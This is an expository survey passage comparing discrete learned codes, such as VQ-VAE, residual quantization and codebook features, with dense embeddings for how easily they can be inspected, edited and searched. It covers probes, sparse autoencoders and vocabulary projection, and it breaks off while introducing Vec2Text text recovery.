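# Discrete Token Sequences and Dense Embeddings: Which Neural Representations Are Easier to Inspect, Edit and Search

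## Dense embeddings, codebooks and how a network learns to produce tokens

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a second of speech, into lists of numbers and passes these from layer to layer until it produces an output. Each list is a dense embedding, a vector of often hundreds or thousands of real numbers, most of them non-zero. A network can also learn to express its intermediate results as a short sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, much as a text is a sequence of words. Many researchers expect the tokens to be easier to read, compare, look up and change than the vectors, but whether they are depends a good deal on what the tokens are and how training produces them.

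### What a dense embedding holds

The useful information in an embedding lies mostly in its position relative to other embeddings. Most of a layer's computation consists of weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Nearly equal vectors give nearly equal sums, so the network treats the corresponding inputs in nearly the same way. Training therefore tends to place inputs that call for the same treatment close together. Directions also carry meaning. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector near the embedding of "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite this as one reason to think of features (properties of the input such as gender or royalty) as directions in the embedding space.

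Elhage and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of a word embedding to be meaningful. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, can completely change the coordinates while leaving the model's outputs exactly the same. Single coordinates are more likely to be meaningful in layers that apply a non-linear function to each number separately. Researchers call these numbers neurons, and some respond to one recognisable thing, though this seems to be rare in large language models.

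One explanation is superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. This works because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, and because most features are absent from most inputs and so rarely interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two yes-or-no features. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present.

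The numbers also vary continuously. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes this as one of two properties that make a network hard to understand, because every feature is always present to some degree. The reader has to decide which degrees matter, whereas a code is either present or absent.

### Vector quantization

Vector quantization, an old signal compression technique, replaces a vector with the most similar entry in a finite list. The list is called a codebook, and its entries are called codes. Each code has an index that identifies it and a vector that the network computes with.

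Suppose a codebook has four codes, numbered 1 to 4, with vectors (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the network produces the vector (0.9, 0.2), its squared distances to the codes are 0.85, 0.05, 1.45 and 0.65. The second code is nearest, so the quantizer replaces the vector with (1,0), which has index 2, at a squared error of 0.05. The vector (0.7, 0.4) also maps to index 2, so the index alone is not enough to tell the two vectors apart.

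van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. They called the result VQ-VAE, for vector-quantised variational autoencoder. An encoder maps the input x to a vector z. The quantizer finds the nearest of K codes,

k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖,

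and a decoder rebuilds the input from e_k without ever receiving z. Most inputs need more than one code. For colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, their encoder produced a 32-by-32 grid of vectors, and each vector became one of 512 codes. That makes 1,024 codes of 9 bits each in place of 393,216 bits of pixels, a reduction of about 43 times. Row by row, the grid is simply a sequence of integers, and a second network can learn which integer tends to follow which.

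Training has to settle the encoder, the decoder and the codes together. In the squared-error form that Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, give in their survey, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

where x̂ is the decoder's output, e is the chosen code, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, and it trains the decoder and the encoder. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The third is the commitment loss, which moves the encoder's output towards the code. In the four-code example the second and third terms both measure the same gap of 0.05, but one drags the code from (1,0) towards (0.9, 0.2) and the other drags the vector back towards (1,0).

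The commitment loss is needed because nothing else fixes the scale of the embedding space. Without it, if the codes learn more slowly than the encoder, the encoder's outputs can keep growing and the codes never catch up. Van den Oord and colleagues set the loss's weight, β, to 0.25 and found about the same results anywhere from 0.1 to 2.0.

Many later systems drop the codebook loss and set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs recently assigned to it. This is close to k-means, the standard method for sorting points into clusters. Each codebook vector should summarise a cluster of encoder outputs (*Generative Models*, 2026). No term in the loss rewards a cluster for matching anything people have a word for. If a code means "dog's ear" or "the vowel in *see*", that is because such a cluster helped the decoder.

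### Getting a gradient past the choice

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each number changed slightly, then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The nearest-code rule would stop the encoder from learning this way from the reconstruction loss. If (0.9, 0.2) moves to (0.9, 0.21), the quantizer still picks the second code, the decoder still receives (1,0), and the loss doesn't change. The slope is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the border between two codes, where the output jumps.

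The usual remedy is to make the hard decision on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass, as though the output were equal to the input. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named this the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, where it was one of four methods they compared for neurons that output only 0 or 1. VQ-VAE does the same with codes. It copies the gradient at the decoder's input, e_k, unchanged to the encoder's output, z, which is possible because both vectors have the same number of coordinates.

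Copying the decoder's gradient to the encoder's output can change which code is chosen, even though the choice itself has no gradient. Suppose that in the running example a larger second coordinate would improve the decoder's output, and the gradient at (1,0) is (0, −2). Applied to the encoder's output with a step size of 0.2, this gradient moves (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.6). (In reality the step changes the encoder's weights, and the commitment loss pulls slightly the other way.) The nearest code is now (1,1), at a squared distance of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for (1,0).

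The estimate is systematically wrong because it gives the slope at the code rather than at the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls it biased "but effective nevertheless". One refinement, the rotation trick, rotates and rescales the gradient according to the angle between the vector and its code and their relative lengths. But the plain version is still in ordinary use, for instance in *Precision Tokenization for Multi-Modal Data in High Energy Physics* (2026).

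The other common route starts from scores in place of distances. The network gives each code i a probability πᵢ, and training needs to sample from those probabilities in a way that lets gradients through. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, began from a known fact: add random noise gᵢ of a particular kind (Gumbel noise, −log(−log u) for a uniform random u between 0 and 1) to each log πᵢ, take the largest, and the result is an exact sample. They then replaced "take the largest" by a smooth version,

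yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

which gives every code a weight between 0 and 1. The decoder receives the weighted mixture of code vectors. The temperature τ sets how nearly the mixture is a single code.

The effect of the temperature τ is easy to compute if we leave out the noise. Suppose the four codes in the example have probabilities 0.05, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.2. At τ = 1 the mixture is (0.9, 0.25), which doesn't match any of the codes. At τ = 0.5 it is about (0.99, 0.08), and at τ = 0.1 it is (1, 0) to several decimal places. Low temperatures make the gradients erratic, so training usually starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

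A mixture is still a dense vector, and its weights can carry information that no single code could. van den Oord and colleagues found this with a related soft-to-hard method: trained from scratch, their decoder always learned to undo the smoothing, "so that no actual quantisation took place." A straight-through variant of Gumbel-softmax avoids the problem by passing on only the winning code and using the smooth weights only for the gradient. On a small handwritten-digit task with twenty ten-way choices, Jang and colleagues measured a higher loss for this variant (107.8) than for the smooth version (101.5), though the ordinary straight-through estimator did worse still (110.9). *vq-wav2vec* (2019), an early speech model with learned codes, implements both the Gumbel route and the nearest-code route, so the choice between them is an engineering decision, and the finished model outputs an index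 either way.

### More than one code per vector

Four codes describe a plane crudely, and enlarging the codebook to add precision soon becomes impractical. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an audio compressor that produces 75 vectors per second on a budget of 6,000 bits per second. Each vector gets 80 bits, so a single codebook that used them all would need 2⁸⁰ entries, more than 10²⁴. Even far smaller codebooks are hard to train because many entries end up unused, according to *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026).

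Residual quantization avoids this problem by also encoding the error. In the example, the first codebook turned (0.9, 0.2) into (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). Suppose a second codebook holds four small corrections: (0.2, 0), (−0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The third is nearest to the remainder, so the vector becomes the pair "2, 3". The decoder receives (1, 0) + (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.2), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Eight stored vectors now give sixteen combinations. In general, Q stages of K codes give up to K^Q combinations but require storing only Q × K vectors, so Zeghidour and colleagues could use their 80 bits with eight codebooks of 1,024 entries.

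They also varied the number of stages at random during training, so the decoder learned to work from the first few codes alone, and one model could run at anything from 3,000 to 18,000 bits per second. The order of the codes therefore matters to a reader. The first code gives the vector's rough position, and each later code is a correction whose effect on the sound depends on the codes before it. Residual codes remain standard in audio. *WaveRVQ* (2026) lists SoundStream and two of its best-known successors, EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec, as relying on them.

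Product quantization cuts a vector into parts and codes each part from its own small codebook. For example, if each half of (0.9, 0.2) has the codebook {0, 1}, then 0.9 is coded as 1 and 0.2 as 0, giving (1, 0). The four corners of the square therefore form a product codebook. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2021) describes how the speech model wav2vec 2.0 joins one entry from each of two 320-entry codebooks, which allows 102,400 combinations. Coding the parts separately ignores any relation between them, which lowers search accuracy in the survey by Li and colleagues. On a standard image-descriptor test, with eight codebooks of 256 codes for each method, product codes ranked a query's true nearest neighbour first 22.4% of the time, compared with 25.9% for residual codes.

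A network can also produce tokens without a learned codebook. In finite scalar quantization, the encoder outputs a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and rounds each to one of a few levels. Five numbers with five levels each give 3,125 possible codes, which form a fixed grid. Only the encoder and decoder are learned, and they arrange the data around the grid. In the same survey's comparison on images, this method performed slightly better than VQGAN, a well-known model with a learned codebook, in both reconstruction and generation.

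### Where the codebook sits

Two systems can have identical codebooks but differ in whether the network ever uses the codes. In VQ-VAE, the decoder works from the codes alone. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), the codes are only training targets, and the main network computes with dense vectors throughout. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) reports that a third arrangement is still widespread in speech work. Researchers collect the vectors at one layer of a trained model, cluster them with k-means, and use the cluster numbers as tokens, though the model itself never computed with those tokens.

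Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks inside a pretrained language model, at its attention heads or after its feedforward blocks, then trained the model further until it could work with them. Each codebook compares the activation with its codes by angle, picks the k most similar, and outputs their unweighted sum, so later layers receive only the chosen codes from that component. The model's running total, to which every component adds its output, is still a dense vector.

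### Things easily mistaken for learned codes

The word "token" already has a meaning in language models. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words and gives each piece an index. These subword tokens also form a finite vocabulary, but a fixed table maps each one to a string of letters that anyone can look up. The table for a learned code gives only a vector, whose meaning is a convention between encoder and decoder. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds into one vocabulary by adding learned "Z-tokens", which a language model generates as shorthand for a long text. Unlike a subword token, which always spells the same letters, a Z-token can expand into different wording in different contexts. One text can also have several valid Z-token sequences.

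"Quantization" is also ambiguous. Engineers use it for storing a model's weights at low precision, say 4 bits per number, to save memory. This rounds each number separately and produces no vocabulary. Finite scalar quantization rounds numbers too, so the difference between this kind of rounding and quantization that produces tokens is largely the number of possible states. Tamkin and colleagues compare capacities for activations. 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each hold 4,096 bits, while one code out of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits and a set of eight codes at most 91. At 14 bits, the same state recurs often enough for a person to collect its occurrences, whereas exact repeats would be very rare at 4,096.

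Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting networks, come much closer to codebooks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The choice of directions is discrete, like a choice of codes, but the weights are continuous. Tamkin and colleagues ask whether a feature is present when its direction has a weight of 0.52. Codes avoid this ambiguity because they have no weights, but they are worse at representing things that come in degrees, such as how positive a film review is, which require several codes or a separate code for each level. Researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder to a frozen network, whereas training with a codebook inside produces a new network that often performs slightly worse.

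### Inspecting, comparing, searching and editing

Four operations matter for judging either kind of representation. Inspecting a representation means describing in words what a part of it stands for, such that the description also holds for inputs the reader has not yet examined. Comparing two representations means finding how similar they are and where they differ. Searching means finding the items in a large collection whose representations contain a given part or are closest to a given example, without checking every item. Editing means changing part of a representation and running the rest of the model from there, so that the output changes in the intended way and in few others.

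## The argument that discrete codes are easier to understand

Tamkin and colleagues make the fullest case for codes, starting from an analogy with software. A programmer might keep a customer's name, a running total and an error flag in three variables, so that each can be read or changed without disturbing the others. Software engineers call this separation of concerns. A dense embedding lacks this separation because it mixes many pieces of information in the same numbers. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks inside a network to make its internal state more like separate variables.

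Their case, together with what later authors have added, amounts to five premises:

1. A layer has a finite set of states, which people can list.
2. A code is either on or off, so no information travels in small values.
3. Two occurrences of a code are exactly identical, so a computer can count and retrieve all of them.
4. An editor can swap one code for another without deciding how strongly to apply it.
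5. A sequence of codes can show how the parts of an input combine.

All five are roughly correct descriptions of the format, but each helps a reader only if a further condition holds. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

### A finite list of states

The list of codes looks most manageable in a small network. One of Tamkin and colleagues' models has four layers and learns to predict digits generated by a simple machine with 100 states. Each feedforward block outputs 128 numbers, or 2,048 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one of 10,000 codes takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, about 1/150 as many. Each layer has four attention heads and one feedforward block, each with its own codebook, so the model uses 20 codes for each digit it reads. The trained model used only about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes available, which shortens the list further.

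Their larger model, which they trained on Wikipedia articles, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Every head has a codebook, and every codebook has eight active codes:

24 × 16 × 8 = 3,072 codes per token.

At one second per code, a person would need 51 minutes to read the state for one token and about 17 hours for a 20-token sentence. Each codebook contributes up to 91 bits, so all 384 contribute up to about 34,900. Dense outputs from the same heads would take 393,216 bits (384 heads, 64 numbers each, 16 bits per number), so the codes make the state about 11 times smaller. It is still about 17 times the size of the small model's 2,048-bit vector, which already seemed too much for a person to read.

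In a blog post about the work, the Stanford AI Lab says a codebook specifies all the states a layer can be in. With one active code, a layer has 10,000 possible states. With eight, it has about 2.5 × 10²⁷, which the codebook determines but does not list. People can still list the codes themselves, but the whole model has up to 3.84 million. At a minute each, describing them all would take one person 32 years of full-time work.

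So nobody can inspect a whole state of this kind by hand. A person could still learn a good deal by following only the few codes that seem to concern football, for instance, and software could help to label the rest. Either way, understanding a code requires a short description that covers the cases in which it appears. A finite list of codes doesn't guarantee that such descriptions exist, and according to the same blog post, many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

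Researchers can train a decoder to turn discrete codes into words. The system in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) compresses images of written reasoning into codes and learns to recover the text from them. A person reads the recovered text rather than the codes, which could follow any convention the decoder has learned.

### On or off

A neuron with an activation of 0.02 looks inactive, but a later layer can multiply it by a large weight. Researchers call this smuggling, because important information passes through values a person would dismiss. Larger values can be ambiguous too. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network that computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from a single activation x and responds to whichever is largest. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so one activation can represent three different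 features. A code avoids both problems because it adds either a fixed vector or nothing.

This protection applies only to information that passes through a codebook. In the 24-layer model just discussed, the feedforward blocks have no codebooks. For each token, they add 24 vectors of 1,024 numbers to the model's running total. At 16 bits per number, that is another 393,216 bits, eleven times the capacity of all the codes. The model may use only a fraction of this capacity, but small values in these vectors can still carry information.

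The argument also requires features to switch on and off with individual codes. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that codes 1 and 2 together might instead stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together for cars. They doubt that a network could learn very complicated schemes like this, because it selects codes by simple similarity. But ruling out such schemes by inspection would be hard, because 10,000 codes form about 50 million pairs.

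Discrete states may also make a model more reliable, whether or not anyone can read them. Tomar (2025), in *The Power of Discreteness (in Language Models)*, argues that rounding to a discrete token at every step keeps small errors from building up, as it does in digital electronics. Rounding would do this even if no code had a meaning people could describe, so a discrete model's reliability isn't evidence that people can understand it.

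### Counting, replacing and combining

Because a code recurs exactly, a researcher can collect every passage in which it was active and look for what they share. If a code appears mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it may be related to fire. To do a similar search with dense vectors, the researcher has to choose how close two vectors must be to count as a match.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) makes the same case for video. If two clips both map to symbol 5, that implies they are alike in some respect, which a statistical test can refute. Liu ran such tests by fitting a codebook of eight symbols to the vectors of a frozen video model and comparing symbol frequencies between pairs of action categories. The frequencies differed reliably, but a symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category, while telling two categories apart takes up to one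 bit. Liu concedes that these tests don't establish what the symbols mean.

Counting how often a code occurs is informative only if the code has the same content each time. Retrieving every example of some content also requires that the content always receive the same code. The Z-tokens of Li and colleagues, the learned shorthand for long texts, do not strictly meet either requirement, so a search for one sequence can miss others that stand for the same text. Paraphrases often share some Z-tokens, however. For example, two differently worded sentences about a government's economic reforms had at least two in common. Li and colleagues describe Z-tokens as interpretable units but decline to claim that each has a fixed meaning.

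Replacing a code is simpler in one respect than the usual way of steering a model, which is to add a vector to its activations. The person steering often has to try many magnitudes for that vector, whereas a code has a fixed length. This removes the choice of magnitude when each codebook has one active code, but only partly removes it when there are eight. Tamkin and colleagues either replaced only the code least similar to the activation or filled all eight places with copies of the new code. Because the codebook adds up its active codes, eight copies contribute eight times as much as one. The editor must also decide how many codebooks to change. For any such edit to work as intended, the old content must not remain elsewhere in the network, and later layers must respond sensibly to a combination of codes they may never have received before.

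The clearest advocates of the premise about combination work in image generation. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) represent an image as a sequence of up to 512 tokens. They combine two images by taking some tokens from each, and have produced pictures that blend a jellyfish with a mushroom. They argue that continuous embeddings don't allow such flexible mixing. A reader can tell from the sequence how the parts combine only if each token contributes much the same thing whatever its neighbours are.

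It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from discreteness. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators with discrete and continuous tokenizers combined familiar elements in new ways equally well, as long as the generator was trained on a continuous objective. In Lavoie and colleagues' system, the image generator averages the embeddings of all the tokens and works from the resulting dense vector.

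### Form without content

The conditions above mostly concern what the codes mean, but quantization determines only their form. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a codebook as imposing a finite format. The loss used to train the codebook has no term for human concepts.

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) object in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* that van den Oord and colleagues never claimed VQ-VAE's codes were interpretable. Later authors added that claim, which Eaton and colleagues trace to an unsupported assumption that disentangled representations are meaningful. A representation is disentangled if each part tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position.

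A finite format doesn't guarantee even disentanglement. Suppose a data set contains red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in equal numbers, and a network describes each picture with two binary digits. In two possible schemes, the first digit gives the shape. The second digit gives the colour in the first scheme, but in the other it is 1 only for red squares and blue circles. Both schemes use all four pairs of digits equally often, and a decoder can rebuild the pictures perfectly from either, so the reconstruction loss gives no reason to prefer the first. Yet in the other scheme, the second digit has no simple name, and changing a square into a circle of the same colour flips both digits.

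*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm given only the data can't distinguish independent continuous factors from mixtures of them. For example, suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow the standard normal distribution. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have the same joint distribution as the original factors, but changing either factor changes both mixtures. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix them so that each mixture depends on every factor and the distribution of the data stays the same. To identify the factors, an algorithm therefore needs labels or built-in assumptions that suit the data.

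Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. All six methods used continuous representations, and the theorem assumes continuous factors, so neither result applies directly to discrete codes. But the example with shapes and colours is discrete and has the same ambiguity.

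### Quantization as a built-in assumption

Locatello's theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement when a model has built-in assumptions, and one reply is that quantization can serve as such an assumption. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) gave each coordinate of the representation its own list of ten permitted values. Two coordinates then form 100 codes from 20 stored numbers, and shifting one of those numbers moves ten codes. The decoder's task is simplest if that number means the same thing in all ten. They also added unusually strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favours simple mappings.

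They scored modularity, the degree to which each coordinate carries information about only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over four image data sets, the results were:

| Method | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 |
| β-VAE, a continuous method | 0.59 |
| Separate value lists, without weight decay | 0.63 |
| One shared value list, with weight decay | 0.68 |
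| Separate value lists, with weight decay | 0.76 |

Quantization clearly helped, but an ordinary codebook did no better than a continuous method that Locatello and colleagues had already tested. VQ-VAE came fairly close to the full method once it too had strong weight decay, which suggests that the preference for simple mappings explains much of the method's success. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in their data sets were discrete, as in their model, and that they don't understand why the method works as well as it does.

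Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the reply in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*. They consider data produced by mixing continuous factors through an unknown smooth, invertible function. Recovering the factors' exact values from the data alone is impossible in general, but under certain conditions an algorithm can recover which interval each value falls in. The probability density of the factors must have at least one sharp jump for each factor, and each jump must occur at the same value of its factor whatever the other factors are. Smooth mixing can bend these jumps but can't create or erase them, so they can be used to reconstruct a grid of intervals. The factors may be correlated, as colour and shape are for bananas. The proof therefore supports codes whose boundaries follow such jumps, whereas a codebook trained for reconstruction puts its boundaries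 wherever they reduce the error.

Real data may not have jumps this sharp, and finding them is difficult. In their follow-up, *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) call the step from the theorem to a practical training criterion "far from straightforward". Their criterion rewards steep changes in an estimate of the density, and it outperformed earlier methods on standard disentanglement benchmarks. They also suggest that coarse categories might suit human readers, because people think of colours as red or blue even though colours vary continuously.

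## What can already be read from a dense embedding

Researchers can already read a good deal from dense vectors, so the codes that replace them have to let a reader learn more. Much of the evidence comes from dense retrievers, the models behind many modern search systems. A dense retriever turns a question into one vector and each passage in a collection into another, then ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's.

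### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a known property of the input from a network's vectors. To train a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, collects vectors h with labels, such as each word's part of speech, and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that the largest entry of Wh + b corresponds to the correct label. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so if it succeeds, the property must lie along directions in the space. A more powerful probe might instead succeed by computing the property from other information in the vectors.

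Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, probed three sentence-embedding models using 20,000 sentences of American English. They examined the vectors of individual words, before the model averages them into one sentence vector. In one model, a linear probe identified a word's part of speech with 89% accuracy, and a non-linear probe with 94%. Probes trained on shuffled inputs did far worse.

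Averaging then removes some of what the probe could read. If a sentence has n words with vectors x₁ to xₙ, and s is their average, then

Ws + b = (1/n) Σ (Wxₜ + b).

The same probe, applied to the sentence vector, returns the average of its scores for the words. This average can show that many of the words are nouns, but not which ones.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a for how positive a film review is and b for whether its spelling is British, and the next layer computes 3a + 0b. A probe for spelling would work perfectly, but deleting b would leave the output unchanged. Real networks can carry unused information like this because training doesn't force a layer to discard it. To show that the network uses a property, a researcher has to change the vector along the probe's direction and check that the output changes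 accordingly. The same problem applies to descriptions of codes based only on the passages in which a code appears.

Probes also need labels, so they can only find properties that someone has thought to look for.

### Projection onto the vocabulary

A language model's output layer converts a vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022) used such a layer to read the embeddings of the retriever DPR. DPR started out as BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's score for word i is vᵢ · g(h), where h is the input vector, vᵢ is the word's embedding and g is a small learned function. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. Retrieval training changed the rest of the network but neither used nor altered this layer. Ram and colleagues fed DPR's embeddings into it without further training.

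The results were surprisingly readable. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the top words included "justices" and the answer, "nine". Ram and colleagues also looked at the words that questions share with the passages that answer them. After retrieval training, 63% of these shared words were among the top 20 for the question and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage, up from 16% and 8% before training.

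The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows which next word a language model would predict if it stopped at a given intermediate layer.

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate, and sometimes it misses the subject. For a passage about "Does He Love You", a duet by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis, the top 20 were mostly pronouns and other common words, such as "they", "he" and "yes", with no mention of a song or either singer. When a word is missing, the reader can't immediately tell whether the embedding lacks it or the output layer fails to show it.

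Some embeddings do seem to lack information about words in their passages. DPR failed to find the right passage for the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", and "michael" ranked low in that passage's projection even though it was in the title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia and found that it tends to accompany retrieval failures. When they added information about the missing words to the embeddings of a stronger retriever than DPR, its average score on a standard set of search benchmarks rose from 43.1% to 44.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the projection had revealed a real fault.

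### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders need no labels during training. In a common version, the encoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc),

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec z + b, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². Each non-zero entry of z gives the strength of one feature.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the embedding has coordinates, with about 32 active for any one embedding. A language model then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and described what they had in common. For example, the description of the strongest feature of a passage about American prices and incomes in the 1960s began "Historical financial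 and social benchmarks 1960".

To test the descriptions, Park and colleagues gave people the features of one passage and asked them to pick that passage out of ten. They were right 94.3% of the time over 600 passages. But the other nine passages were random, so knowing the topic would usually have been enough.

The features also leave out information that retrieval depends on. Park and colleagues measured this loss by searching with the rebuilt vectors. The search score in the table is the average of 1/rank for the first correct passage, counting zero if it falls outside the top ten. The original embeddings scored 0.411. For the last column, a language model was given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't activate it, and had to find the odd one out.

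| Active features | Fraction of variance explained | Search score | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.84 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Using more active features reproduces the embedding more faithfully but makes each feature harder to recognise. The most readable version loses a fifth of the embedding's search score.

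### Why the features still need labels

A trained sparse autoencoder outputs feature numbers and strengths. A reader can't tell what feature 8983 means until someone examines the texts that activate it, and the same is true of a discrete code. Those texts may have nothing in common, because sparsity limits how many inputs a feature responds to but not which ones (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Coherent Representations*).

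Labels can be wrong or too narrow, so they need testing on new texts. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested labels for medical search in *Explanations that Transfer*. A language model wrote a label for each feature from five passages and five queries that strongly activated it, plus two passages that didn't. The same kind of model then used only the label to predict whether the feature would be active on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.44 on the collection that supplied the labels and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others.

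Five doctors attempted a similar task, and their averaged answers were right in 27 of 30 cases. But the features came from the 60 that scored best in the automatic test, so this result is weak evidence about typical features.

One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how a feature's label can mislead. The question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activates a feature labelled "pandemic impact". The feature presumably responds to the impact of many things, but the texts used to label it happened to concern a pandemic.

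The labels can still help to explain a search error. For a question about laboratory monitoring of newborns on retinoids, a class of drugs, Bouchacourt and Brison's search system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and a passage containing the answer twenty-third. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance favoured the acne passage, and only the infant health feature favoured the passage with the answer. This explains an error of the modified system, which ranked passages by their sparse features. The original dense retriever may have ranked them differently for other reasons.

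Tehenan and colleagues trained their features to predict grammatical labels as well as to rebuild the vectors, which avoided labelling the features afterwards. One of the 64 features mostly picked out adjectives such as "technical" and "major". This training makes features easier to name, but the researcher must choose the properties first, as with probes.

### Are the features the model's own units?

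Even an accurately labelled feature may not be a unit that the network computes with. Suppose a network stores colour and shape separately, using four perpendicular directions of length 1 for red, blue, square and circle. It represents a red square as the sum of the red and square directions. A sparse autoencoder could learn these four directions and use two at a time, each with weight 1. It could also learn one direction of length 1 for each combination, such as "red square", and use one at a time with weight √2 ≈ 1.41.

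Both versions rebuild every vector exactly with four features. The second has fewer active features and a smaller total weight (1.41 against 2), so it scores better under common sparsity penalties. A reader would easily understand "red square" and wrongly conclude that the network represents it as a single thing.

Critics argue that the problem is general, in papers titled *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). If two runs on the same data produce different lists of features, at most one can be the network's own list of units, and the reconstruction loss may not show which.

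In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the word-level vectors of three retrievers and used the 32,768 resulting features as search terms. The same procedure gave only about half the search score on a BERT model without retrieval training, so the useful features seem to depend on what the model learns in retrieval training.

Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort the features by type. About a third tracked particular words, such as "bridge", a tenth tracked narrow concepts, such as buying, and most of the rest tracked broad topics, such as archaeology. A manual check of 500 of these judgements found no disagreements. Clavié and colleagues still list incomplete features and possible dependence on the training data among the method's unsolved limitations.

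In Bouchacourt and Brison's tests, labels predicted the activity of sparse features better than the activity of the embedding's original coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines random baselines, which are a stricter comparison because sparse features might look meaningful even if their directions were arbitrary.

On this evidence, sparse features are a useful description of a dense vector, but probably one of several possible ones. They may be enough to show what a passage's embedding contains, but they aren't enough to explain how the network reaches its output. Codes built into a network have an advantage in explaining the output, since later layers receive them. But a code could also stand for a combination such as "red square", so this advantage doesn't make codes simpler to understand.

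### Recovering the text

The reader can also try to turn the embedding back into text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied this as a threat to privacy, because companies often store embeddings with outside services on the assumption that they hide the original text. Their method, Vec2Text, works as follows:

1. A language model guesses the text from its embedding, e.
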